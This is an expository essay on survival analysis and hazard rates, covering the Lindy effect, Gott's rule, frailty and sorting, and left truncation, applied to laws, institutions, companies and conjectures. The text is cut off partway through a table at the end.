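# Age-dependent hazard rates and whether arrangements grow more durable as they persist

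## Hazard rates and what it means to grow more durable

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before some event ends them. Engineers apply it to springs and fuses, actuaries to policyholders, and political scientists to laws and constitutions. Given enough records, it can show whether a rule that has stood for ten years is safer now than it was in its first year. The rule may be safer because people have formed habits around it and come to defend it, or less safe because it has become outdated. The same question applies to any arrangement, meaning any rule, institution, regime, standard or system that people could keep or undo. The event that ends an arrangement is its reversal.

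Whether arrangements grow more durable as they persist depends on the hazard rate, which is the rate at which survivors of a given age end, per unit of time. If a thousand rules reach their tenth birthday and about 30 of them end in the following year, the hazard rate at age ten is about 3% a year. Rules that ended earlier aren't counted. A ten-year-old rule is more durable than it used to be if the hazard rate is lower at age ten than in year one.

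A ninety-year-old rule has grown more durable if it has a better chance of lasting the next ten years than a new rule has of lasting its first ten. Comparing their chances of reaching a hundred doesn't test this. The older rule has the better chance however the hazard rate changes with age, because it has only ten years left to get through.

Two more quantities complete the toolkit. The survival function, S(t), is the probability of lasting beyond age t. The cumulative hazard, Λ(t), is the hazard rate λ added up from age zero to age t. To see how they connect, cut time into short steps of length Δt. In each step a fraction λΔt of the survivors drops out, so each step multiplies the surviving share by 1 − λΔt, which for a short step is very nearly e^(−λΔt). Multiplying all those factors together means adding their exponents, and the result is

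S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), where Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds.

The cumulative hazard can go above 1 because it isn't a probability. When it reaches 1, about 37% of the original group remains, and about 5% remains when it reaches 3.

### Flat, falling and rising hazards

Suppose the hazard rate is 3% a year at every age. Then S(t) = e^(−0.03t), so half of all such arrangements are gone after about 23 years, and about 5% last a century. Age makes no difference, so a new arrangement and one that has already stood for fifty years each have a 74% chance of lasting another ten. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. The exponential distribution is the only continuous lifetime distribution that has it, because it is the only one with a constant hazard. The textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* illustrates the property with a fuse. If a fuse doesn't weaken with use and power surges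 arrive at a constant rate, a used fuse that hasn't blown is as good as a new one. A candle that has burned for four of its expected five hours is not as good as a new one, because it has only about an hour left.

Some human institutions seem to grow no more durable with age. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found an approximately constant hazard rate, with a half-life of about a decade whatever the company's age.

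A falling hazard is what people usually have in mind when they talk of something becoming entrenched. Some metals harden as they are worked, and programs shed bugs as programmers find them. *Decreasing Failure Rates and Related Issues in the Social Sciences* lists human cases: the longer people have stayed in a job, in a home, on strike or out of crime after prison, the lower their chance of leaving that state in the next period. (A falling hazard is also one source of the Lindy effect, the tendency for expected remaining life to increase with age.)

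Wear produces the opposite pattern. In an example from the textbook chapter, a type of spring has a 62% chance of running for 400 hours when new. After 200 hours of use, it has only a 55% chance of running for another 400.

The Weibull distribution covers all three shapes with one formula. Its survival function is S(t) = exp(−(bt)^κ), where b sets the time scale and κ sets the shape, and its hazard rate is κb(bt)^(κ−1). The hazard falls with age if κ is below 1, stays flat if κ equals 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The table compares three arrangements with the same half-life as in the 3% example, about 23 years, so that only the shape differs.

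| Hazard | κ | New: lasts 10 years | Aged 10: lasts 10 more | New: lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 63% | 83% | 24% |
| Flat | 1 | 74% | 74% | 5% |
| Rising | 2 | 88% | 68% | about 2 in a million |

With a falling hazard, the ten-year-old rule is twenty percentage points more likely than a new one to survive the following decade, but rules face a high risk in their early years. Rules with equal half-lives can also have vastly different chances of lasting for centuries, so we can infer little about such long-term survival from an average lifespan alone.

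The Weibull model can't describe a hazard that changes direction, as some real ones do. Machines often follow a bathtub curve, with a hazard that is high at first, flat in mid-life and high again at the end. Landmark US laws show roughly the opposite pattern. In *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*, published by The Christian Science Monitor, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa reports that the hazard of repeal rises until the fifth two-year Congress after enactment, then declines, reaching about 4% after twenty Congresses. These laws are therefore most vulnerable at about ten years old and become more durable after that. Ragusa attributes the early rise to flaws that emerge during implementation and bring lawmakers back to the statute. In *Undoing Past Policies*, he writes that interest groups and citizens who benefit from a law later organize to keep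 it.

### When a falling hazard allows permanence

An arrangement whose hazard rate keeps falling has some chance of lasting forever only if the rate falls fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

If the hazard rate at age t is a/t, counting from age 1, then doubling the age halves the risk. The cumulative hazard is a·ln(t), which grows very slowly but without limit, so reversal is certain eventually. The survival function is S(t) = t^(−a). With a = 0.5, the hazard at age 100 is only half a percent a year, but just 10% of arrangements reach that age and 1% reach age 10,000. The number left halves each time the age quadruples.

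If the hazard is a/t², doubling the age cuts the risk to a quarter. The cumulative hazard between age 1 and age t is a(1 − 1/t), which never exceeds a, so the survival function levels off at e^(−a). If a = 0.5, an arrangement at age 1 has a 61% chance of lasting forever. Once it reaches age t, that chance is e^(−a/t), or about 95% at age 10 and 99.5% at age 100. Toby Ord (2023) makes the general point in *The Lindy Effect* that when the cumulative hazard stays bounded, the chance of lasting forever rises with age.

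Many textbooks rule out by definition the possibility that the event never happens. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis*, for example, requires the cumulative hazard to go to infinity. Statisticians call a distribution that doesn't meet this requirement improper, but *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) treats the distinction as purely a matter of terminology, since the probabilities sum to one once infinity is allowed as a lifetime. The standard example of an improper distribution is a model Berkson and Gage published in 1952, in which a fixed share of the group, the cure fraction, never experiences the event. Those members are exempt from the outset, so the survival curve can flatten without anyone becoming more durable.

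*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the condition to civilization as a whole, with human extinction or a comparably complete and permanent loss of welfare as the event. Long-run survival is possible in its model only if total risk over all future time is finite, so the yearly risk must head toward zero. If the risk settled at 0.1% a year, catastrophe would still be certain eventually, and civilization would have a half-life of about 700 years. Whether the total is finite also depends on how fast the risk falls. In one of the paper's examples, technology pushes risk up in proportion to (1 + t)^k while safeguards push it down in proportion to (1 + t)^(−2). With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard comes to 2, which leaves a survival chance of about 14%. With k = 1.5, the yearly risk still falls forever, but the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

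An arrangement that is certain to end eventually can still last a very long time. If the hazard is a/t with a = 0.05, about 71% of arrangements that reach age 1 also reach age 1,000. No finite set of records can show whether an arrangement is certain to end or has some chance of lasting forever, because that depends on the hazard at ages nobody has observed yet. Daepp and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Their fitted curve had to include a constant for the companies still alive when the data stopped, which limited what they could infer about immortal firms.

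### What counts as the end

All of this assumes that we can tell when an arrangement has ended. Columbia Public Health's methods guide, *Time-To-Event Data Analysis*, calls for clear definitions of the target event, the time origin and the time scale. These are easy enough to define for hospital deaths, but for institutions each one is a choice that can change the answer by an order of magnitude.

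A company's estimated hazard rate depends heavily on what counts as its death. Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales for any reason. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of these deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Including companies still alive when the data ended, they estimated a hazard rate of 5.8% a year, a half-life of about 12 years. If only bankruptcy and liquidation count as death, and we assume the mix of causes is the same at every age, the rate falls to just under 0.5% a year, a half-life of about 150 years. This second figure is rough because the causes of many deaths were recorded as "other" or "unlisted". Whether a company still exists after a rival buys it depends partly on the question being studied.

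A law's measured hazard rate depends on whether amendment, partial repeal or only full repeal counts as its end. Ragusa's dataset, as he explained in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, covers landmark laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and records a repeal when Congress formally repeals at least one provision. By that measure, he put the chance of some repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, at between 52% and 69% in a single Congress, depending on who won the coming elections. He attributed these high odds mostly to the law's length, which he guessed was around 1,300 provisions. Congress rarely repeals an entire law. The Republican majority that took office in 2017 failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act but amended it to cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0, which left the statute in place and the mandate without force. The hump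 in Ragusa's hazard curve therefore describes the risk that a law loses at least one provision, and the risk of full repeal may follow a different curve. Counting every amendment as an end would change the results again, since Brenner and Fazekas's *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift* describes European laws that legislatures frequently modify shortly after enactment.

Constitutions pose the same problem, because the label given to a change may not match its size. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, call a change an amendment if its makers follow the existing constitution's amending procedure, and a replacement if they don't. South Korea has overhauled its constitution through amendments, while Afghanistan in 1990 made minor changes and proclaimed a new one. Still, the rule separates large changes from small ones fairly well on average.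 Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation between a new constitution and its predecessor is 0.53, compared with 0.98 between a constitution's versions before and after amendment.

The rule misses a constitution that remains in legal force after it has stopped working, a gap that Elkins and colleagues acknowledge. Democracies raise the same difficulty. A coup has a date, but democratic erosion, the weakening of a democracy by its own elected leaders, usually happens in steps, so a dataset that records only collapses will count an eroded democracy as a survivor.

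### When age starts again

Choosing the time origin is as hard as choosing the event. If a legislature replaces a thirty-year-old regulator's mandate, staff and powers, it is unclear whether to treat the regulator as thirty years old or as new.

In reliability engineering, *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) distinguishes a system's age, the time since it was new, from its virtual age, which describes its present condition. A system with a virtual age of ten years behaves exactly like a new system that has reached age ten without failing. A perfect repair resets the virtual age to zero, while a minimal repair gets the system running again without changing its virtual age. Other models fall between these two cases. In Brown and Proschan's model, each repair is perfect with some fixed probability and minimal otherwise. In one of Kijima's models, each repair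 multiplies the virtual age by some factor, so a factor of one half would reduce a virtual age of twenty years to ten.

A redesign that resets an arrangement's age to zero makes it more likely to last if its hazard rate rises with age, and less likely if the rate falls. In the table above, resetting a ten-year-old arrangement raises its chance of lasting another decade from 68% to 88% in the first case and lowers it from 83% to 63% in the second. An analyst who keeps measuring age from the original founding date will fail to distinguish these cases.

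Even once the event and the starting date are defined, a hazard rate can change with age for two reasons, which Elbers and Ridder (1982) separate in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*. In true duration dependence, the passage of time changes the individual's own risk. In spurious duration dependence, only the mix of survivors changes, because members differ in frailty (an unobserved, lasting difference in how likely they are to fail). *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (2025) gives an example of both. People who have been out of work for a long time have poorer prospects partly because discouragement and employers' prejudice build up, and partly because the most employable people found jobs early.

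## The Lindy effect and what age alone can predict

Often all we know about an arrangement is how long it has lasted. If the Lindy effect holds, that alone helps predict its future, because things that have lasted longer tend to have more time left. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen, and a 1964 anecdote by Albert Goldman about predicting the length of a comedian's career from past exposure. Benoît Mandelbrot stated the idea as a law in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), writing that a person's collected works will on average grow by as much as they already contain. Ord, who traces this history, isn't sure that Goldman and Mandelbrot had the same principle in mind. Nassim Taleb applied the idea well beyond careers in *Antifragile* (2012). On his account, a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives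 ten more years, for another fifty after that.

People use the term "Lindy effect" for claims of different strength. The broad claim, which is all Taleb officially holds, is that remaining life grows with age. This is true whenever the hazard rate keeps falling. For example, under the falling Weibull hazard from the earlier table, with κ = 0.5 and a half-life of 23 years, median remaining life is 23 years for a new arrangement, about 54 years for a ten-year-old one and about 119 years for a hundred-year-old one. Remaining life grows, but not in proportion to age. The narrow claims are that either the mean remaining life equals the present age, as Mandelbrot had it, or the median does.

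### Pareto lifetimes

Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy’s Law*, connected the narrow claims to the Pareto distribution, the power law that economists use for incomes. An arrangement now aged t₀ lasts beyond age t with probability

S(t) = (t₀/t)^α,

where the exponent α sets how fast survival drops. This is the a/t hazard from earlier, with α in place of a. The mean remaining life is the area under the curve beyond t₀, which comes to t₀/(α − 1) if α is above 1, so it equals the present age only when α = 2. The median remaining life ends where S(t) = ½, at age t₀ × 2^(1/α), so it equals the present age only when α = 1.

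In the median case, a ten-year-old arrangement has a one-in-two chance of reaching age 20, one in three of reaching 30 and one in ten of reaching 100. Its hazard rate is 10% a year at age ten and 1% a year at age 100.

No distribution can satisfy both narrow claims. With exponent 2, a few very long-lived cases pull the mean up to ten years while the median stays at about four. With exponent 1, the mean is infinite because the area under the curve is infinite. Ord concludes that anyone who believes in a narrow Lindy effect has to choose one of the two claims. He finds the median version more workable, partly because an infinite mean depends entirely on lifespans far longer than any observed.

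Applied literally to something brand new, all these formulas give a remaining life of zero. A shifted version, the Pareto distribution of the second kind, avoids this by adding a fixed amount to the age. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, an operations research paper that uses strike durations as its example, proves that this is the only distribution whose median remaining life rises in a straight line with age.

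Taleb suggested in 2021 that a random walk could produce such lifetimes. Suppose everything starts with the same robustness, which is equally likely to drift up or down, and each thing fails when its robustness hits a floor. Few things fail early, since it takes time to drift down that far. Later the survival curve approaches a Pareto tail with exponent ½, and median remaining life approaches three times the present age. The survivors are sturdier on average than they were at the start, but only because those that drifted down to the floor are gone. As Ord puts it, a long past is evidence of present robustness but does not cause it.

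The choice of exponent matters a great deal for a ten-year-old arrangement:

| Exponent | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Reaches 20 | Reaches 30 | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean equals age) | 4 years | 10 years | 25% | 11% | 1% |
| 1 (median equals age) | 10 years | infinite | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| ½ (random walk) | 30 years | infinite | 71% | 58% | 32% |

### Gott's argument from a random moment

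The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the median rule without assuming anything about how lifetimes are distributed. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, reproduces his reasoning. The timing of the visit wasn't special, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If Gott was at the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and three times as long remained, which meant 24 more years. If he was at the end of it, a third as long remained, or two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

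Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993, mostly using 95% ranges. A random moment has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of a thing's life, in which case its remaining life is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. The chance that its remaining life is at least Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). With Y = 2, the ten-year-old arrangement has a one-in-three chance of reaching 30, the same as under the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

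Gott then tested his method. Ferris (1999), in *How to Predict Everything*, describes how Gott took the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker* on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared, and phoned each theatre for its opening date. By 2016, 42 of the shows had closed, all within their predicted ranges. Gott also tested the method on the 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper appeared. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the human spaceflight program*, reports a 94.55% success rate for the leaders, with one case undecided, assuming nobody still in office serves past the age of 100.

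Such results give little support to the Lindy effect, because they would have come out much the same if plays and leaders had grown more fragile with age. Suppose everyone in a population dies at exactly 80, and once a year we estimate each person's remaining life as equal to their age. The estimate is 60 years too short at age 10 and 60 years too long at age 70. Half of all the estimates are too low and half are too high, so they are perfectly calibrated, but they are off by 40 years on average, while anyone who knew the lifespan would make no error. Ord shows that this even split holds for every distribution of lifespans. The true median remaining life, read off the survival curve, is just as well calibrated and has the smallest average error. It matches Gott's estimate only when lifespans follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

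In 1996, Gott calculated from world actuarial tables that 96% of people would die within his 95% ranges, even though human death rates rise steeply in later life. The 94% figure for world leaders therefore shows that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day in their careers, but not whether long-serving leaders were safer than new ones.

The ranges are also very wide, with the upper end more than 1,500 times the lower. Gott's range for the musical *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days, was 100 more days to 415 more years. Caves argues that critics should focus instead on the high probabilities the rule assigns to very long futures. In November 1999, when *Cats* was still running, the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of lasting at least another 68 years.

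To test this, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his university department. For each of the six dogs over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, so the bets would have earned him $3,000 on average. Gott declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet. Gott replied that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. Caves agrees, but thinks this concedes his point, because the rule then holds only for someone who doesn't know the dog's age. Once the age is known, the right comparison is with other dogs that have reached the same age.

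Gott also gave a Bayesian argument. A person with no idea how long something will last might treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, which makes the probability density of a total lifespan T proportional to 1/T. A longer lifespan contains more moments at which the person could have come across the thing, so the chance of finding it at exactly its present age shrinks by a further factor of 1/T. The product, 1/T², gives the Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Caves objects that a thing that lasts twice as long is also twice as likely to exist when someone looks, which cancels the extra factor. The person is then left with their original beliefs about the lifespan, except that the present age rules out any shorter lifespan.

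Caves grants that Gott's rule follows if it assumes complete ignorance about things found already in progress, rather than about everything that ever started. But the rule still applies only where there is no identifiable time scale, and human institutions nearly always have one, because people's loyalties and an institution's management turn over within a generation or so. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of publishing for at least another 123 years. With a constant hazard rate of one in sixty a year, on the scale of a human lifetime, Caves puts the chance at 13%. With a hazard rate that falls with age but keeps the sixty-year scale, he gets about 30%. He doesn't defend either model in detail, and nobody had the data to choose between them, but the range of estimates suggests how little could be predicted from the journal's age alone.

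### Which things show the effect

Ord separates an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in records of how long things lasted, from an epistemic one, which appears in a rational person's estimates. The epistemic effect depends on what the person knew beforehand, so we can't use records to refute it in the same way as the empirical one. It can arise even from a flat hazard rate if nobody knows how high the rate is. The two effects coincide when the person knows the full distribution of lifespans. Daepp and colleagues found a roughly constant hazard for companies, which is evidence against an empirical effect there, but someone who had never seen those records could still reasonably expect an older company to have more years left.

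Taleb limits the effect to non-perishable things, such as books and technologies, which have no natural limit on their lifespan as people and food do. He thinks that a non-perishable thing must have an informational component. Ord finds exceptions in both directions. Many insects, rodents, frogs and grasses are perishable but still show the effect, because most of the young die early and the death rate then falls over much of the lifespan. An atom of a known radioactive isotope has no upper limit on its lifespan and never wears out, but its hazard is constant, so its age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Having an informational component doesn't determine whether the effect applies either, since buildings can show it and humans don't, even though humans carry a genetic code that helps them repair damage.

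Taleb also says that the effect holds at every level of detail, for each type of car as well as for cars in general. Isotopes are a counterexample here too, because a mixed collection of them shows the effect even though no single isotope does. The shape of the hazard rate is a better guide than the kind of object, but finding that shape requires records.

Mathematical conjectures are a good test case because they don't wear out and mathematicians usually know when each was stated and settled. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, dated 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them settled and 84 still open. A constant hazard of 1% a year, which implies an average wait of a century, fitted about as well as anything else they tried. Distributions with exponential tails fitted slightly better than power laws, which is mild evidence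 against a narrow Lindy effect, but the differences weren't significant. They also warned that the number of mathematicians had been growing roughly exponentially, so the amount of work done on a problem in a year was not the same in 1850 as in 2000.

### Age and pressure

That warning has since become much more important. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so adding a certain number of variables always doubles the minimum work. Researchers widely believed this and derived many other results from it. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, as Lance Fortnow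 explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also had a refutation, and an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The hypothesis was false from the day it was stated, so 27 years of survival and a large body of dependent work did nothing to strengthen it. Its age could only be evidence. By Gott's rule, a 27-year-old thing has about a 3.6% chance of ending in the following year. Yet Anthropic's AI refuted two other long-trusted assumptions about the difficulty of computing problems, on 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, at around the same time. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had drafted a note two years earlier on why he believed all three assumptions. He published it unchanged in Computational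 Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first reason was that many people had worked on these problems without success, which he called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

The age of an unsolved problem is useful as evidence of how much human effort it has withstood. Suppose that Gott's rule holds for the total effort spent on a problem, rather than for years, and that the effort has been steady for 27 years. If the yearly effort then rises 27-fold, the next year doubles the total, and the chance that the problem is solved in that year is 50% instead of 3.6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but progress on an old colouring problem shows a similar pattern. The problem asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in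 my lifetime....were*, recounts that the lower bound stood at four for nearly 70 years, until Aubrey de Grey raised it to five in 2018. OpenAI's AI raised it to six only eight years later, by an entirely different approach.

Some things last even under greater pressure. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, was still open in December 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help with many related problems, since translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If P versus NP stays open through several years of this kind of attack, those years will be better evidence of its difficulty than the same number of years in the 1980s.

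Unlike conjectures, laws and institutions are things people can strengthen over time, but their age needs the same adjustment. A rule that has survived ten repeal attempts in ten years has a better record than one that has gone forty years without any.

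## How sorting and missing records make risk seem to fall with age

A group's hazard rate can fall a long way even when no member's own rate changes. Suppose a country opens 1,000 agencies at once. Half are fragile and half are sturdy. At every age, the fragile agencies have a hazard rate of 20% a year and the sturdy ones 1%. The group's hazard rate starts at the average of the two, 10.5%. After ten years, about 68 fragile agencies and 452 sturdy ones are left, and the group's rate is about 3.5%. After twenty years, nine fragile agencies and 409 sturdy ones are left, and the group's rate is 1.4%.

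This early loss of fragile members, called sorting, produces a strong Lindy effect. Median remaining life is about 11 years for a new agency and 55 years for a ten-year-old one, even though each agency's own prospects are the same at age ten as on the day it opened.

Someone who knows only that an agency is ten years old is right to put its risk at 3.5%, whatever the cause of the decline, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to make agencies last. Suppose the government protects all 1,000 from closure for ten years and then withdraws the protection. If agencies become more durable simply by staying open, their hazard rate will then be about 3.5%. If sorting explains the whole decline, the protection will have kept all 500 fragile agencies in the group, and the hazard rate will still be 10.5% when it ends.

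Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe the same effect in human mortality. In one of their examples, better medicine halves everyone's death rate before the age of 24 and leaves it unchanged afterwards. The observed death rate after 24 then rises, because more of the frail survive past that age. Doctors who treat older patients seem to be getting worse results, even though no patient's risk of death has risen.

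### How fast sorting lowers the hazard rate

The speed of sorting depends on how much the surviving members of the group differ from each other. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2023), in *Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model*, prove an exact version of this for any mixture of members. In terms of yearly rates, it says that

change in the group's hazard = average change in members' own hazards − variance of hazards among survivors.

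Because each agency's own hazard rate is constant, the group's hazard rate falls at a speed equal to the variance in hazard rates among the surviving agencies. That variance is about 0.009 at the start, so the group's hazard rate is falling by 0.9 percentage points a year. By age twenty, when nearly all the survivors are sturdy, it is falling by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. A variance can't be negative, so sorting can never raise a group's hazard rate. Alvarez and colleagues point out that the result generalizes R. A. Fisher's theorem of natural selection, in which the variance in fitness determines how fast fitness improves.

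Most groups don't divide neatly into two types. The standard model gives each member a hazard rate of aλ, where λ is the group's average at the start and a is the member's frailty. Frailty averages 1 and follows a gamma distribution with variance θ. Statisticians choose the gamma distribution mainly because it keeps the algebra simple, as *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* acknowledges. A member with frailty a survives to age t with probability e^(−aλt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives the group's survival function, S(t) = (1 + θλt)^(−1/θ), and the hazard rate that goes with it is

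λ/(1 + θλt).

With λ = 10% and θ = 1, the group's hazard rate falls from 10% to 5% after ten years, 3.3% after twenty and 0.9% after a hundred. At great ages the hazard rate approaches 1/(θt), which doesn't depend on λ. For these values, the survival function is the shifted Pareto distribution from the previous section, and median remaining life equals present age plus ten years. So a group can follow Gott's rule closely even though each member's hazard rate stays constant.

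Sorting can also hide decline. Suppose every member of the group wears out, so that the hazard rate of a member with average frailty rises by two percentage points a year. If θ is still 1, the group's hazard rate climbs to 10% at age ten, then falls to 8% at age twenty and 6% at age thirty. By then a member with average frailty would face a hazard rate of 60%, but almost none are left. Vaupel and Yashin argue in *The Deviant Dynamics* that death rates for individual people rise faster than the rates observed for whole generations.

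Vaupel and Yashin show that two groups are enough to produce almost any shape of curve:

- **A steady fall.** Fewer released prisoners return to crime the longer they have been out, one of the standard social examples of a falling hazard. The pattern would look the same if some were reformed and others incorrigible, each with a constant risk.
- **A bathtub.** If half of a batch of machines are lemons with a constant hazard and the other half slowly wear out, the hazard of the whole batch falls and then rises. An engineer who watches only the early years will see a steady fall, even though no machine is getting safer.
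- **A hump.** Divorce rates rise in the early years of marriage and then decline. Vaupel and Yashin get this pattern by assuming that 95% of couples face a steadily rising risk and 5% are immune. In their example, the observed rate peaks at about 6.4% around age 44, in arbitrary units of time, and is below 1% by age 75.

The hump is similar in shape to Ragusa's curve for landmark US laws. He credits the later decline in that curve to the laws' beneficiaries, but it could also fall because the laws with the most vulnerable provisions had already lost one of them. We can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right. Political scientists use a related model for democracies, in which some are immune to failure.

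### One arrangement with an unknown hazard rate

The same arithmetic applies to a single arrangement when nobody knows its hazard rate. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the basic case in 1814, as Ord recounts. An urn holds an unknown mix of white and black balls. Someone draws n balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and all n are white. Laplace assumed that every possible share of black balls was equally likely beforehand, and asked how likely the next ball is to be black.

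If the share of black balls is p, the chance of n white draws in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 white draws is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that another white ball follows n white ones. The chance of a black ball is therefore 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If each year counts as one draw, and a black ball means the law ends, a law that has stood for 10 years has a 1 in 12 chance of ending in the next year, and one that has stood for 50 has a 1 in 52 chance.

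The mix in the urn stays the same, and only our estimate of it changes. Ord extends the idea to continuous time. Suppose an arrangement has a constant hazard rate k, and we know only that k lies between 0 and K, with every value equally likely. Averaging e^(−kt) over those values gives an effective survival function of (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). When Kt is large, this is very nearly 1/(Kt), so the effective hazard rate tends to 1/t. The effective rate falls because each year of survival is evidence against the higher values of k. If K is 20% a year, the effective rate starts at 10%, falls to 6.9% after ten years and 4.6% after twenty, and is almost exactly 2% after fifty.

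The effect can appear even if we know the arrangement is deteriorating. Ord considers a hazard rate of kt^β, which rises with age when β is positive, and again treats all values of k from 0 to K as equally likely. The survival function still ends in a power-law tail, now with exponent β + 1, so the effective hazard rate eventually falls as (β + 1)/t. The effect disappears only if the hazard rate grows exponentially or faster. Ord suggests this may be why human lifespans don't show it, since our death rates rise exponentially in later life.

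The effective hazard rate can keep falling towards zero only if k has some chance of being arbitrarily close to zero. If k is certain to exceed some floor, the survival function eventually becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades. Suppose k lies between 1% and 20% a year. The effective hazard rate is about 3% after fifty years and 2% after a hundred, and then falls slowly towards 1%. Median remaining life never exceeds 69 years. A danger that threatens every arrangement of a certain kind creates such a floor. If there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would end any constitution, a constitution's own long record can't bring its hazard rate below 1%.

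### Proschan's air conditioners

The classic evidence of sorting comes from aircraft maintenance. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan 2000, a reprint of a 1963 paper) studied the time between successive failures of the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. When Proschan pooled the intervals from all the planes, the hazard rate seemed to fall with time since the last failure, as if an air conditioner became more reliable the longer it ran. But each plane had its own constant hazard rate. The pooled rate fell because an air conditioner that had run for a long time without failing was more likely to be on a plane with a lower hazard rate.

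*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* describes how Proschan checked each plane for a trend in its failure times and, combining the results, found no significant one. He then applied the same test to the pooled intervals between failures. If every plane had the same constant hazard rate, a result as extreme as his would have occurred only about seven times in a thousand.

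The same review also reanalyzes the data with a model that allows for hidden differences between systems and a trend over each system's whole life. It confirms the differences, with a frailty variance of about 0.11, but also finds that the systems failed slightly more often as they aged (p = 0.022). Doubling a system's age raised its estimated failure rate by about 12%. The systems may therefore have been slowly wearing out even though the pooled intervals suggested that they improved with running time.

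Individual planes don't all follow the average trend. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) reports that failures on Plane 7912 came closer and closer together, while those on Plane 7913 spread out. It estimates that each interval on Plane 7913 was about 1.4% longer than the one before, though the confidence interval includes zero change.

Even for a single plane, a constant hazard rate may be too simple. *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) lists 30 intervals for Plane 7912, ranging from 1 to 261 flying hours and averaging about 60. The paper follows Proschan in fitting a constant hazard rate to them. At that average, a constant rate implies that half the intervals should be shorter than about 41 hours, but half were 21 hours or less. With so few intervals, this could be chance. The plane's failure rate could also have changed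 over time, which would make its own intervals a mixture from good and bad periods. Proschan's main finding doesn't depend on this, because hidden differences between planes show up in the later analysis too.

### Arrangements missing from the record

Missing records can distort a hazard rate as badly as hidden differences can. If 20% of another 1,000 agencies close in their first year and 10% of the survivors close in each year after that, 800 are left after one year, 720 after two and 648 after three. A government register started two years after they opened would list the 720 survivors and omit the 280 agencies that had already closed. Statisticians call this left truncation, which means that a dataset leaves out cases that ended before observation began.

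The table compares three ways of estimating the yearly risk of closure from this register.

| Year of life | True risk | All 720 counted from founding | Age counted from registration | Counted only once observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 10% | no data |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% | no data |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

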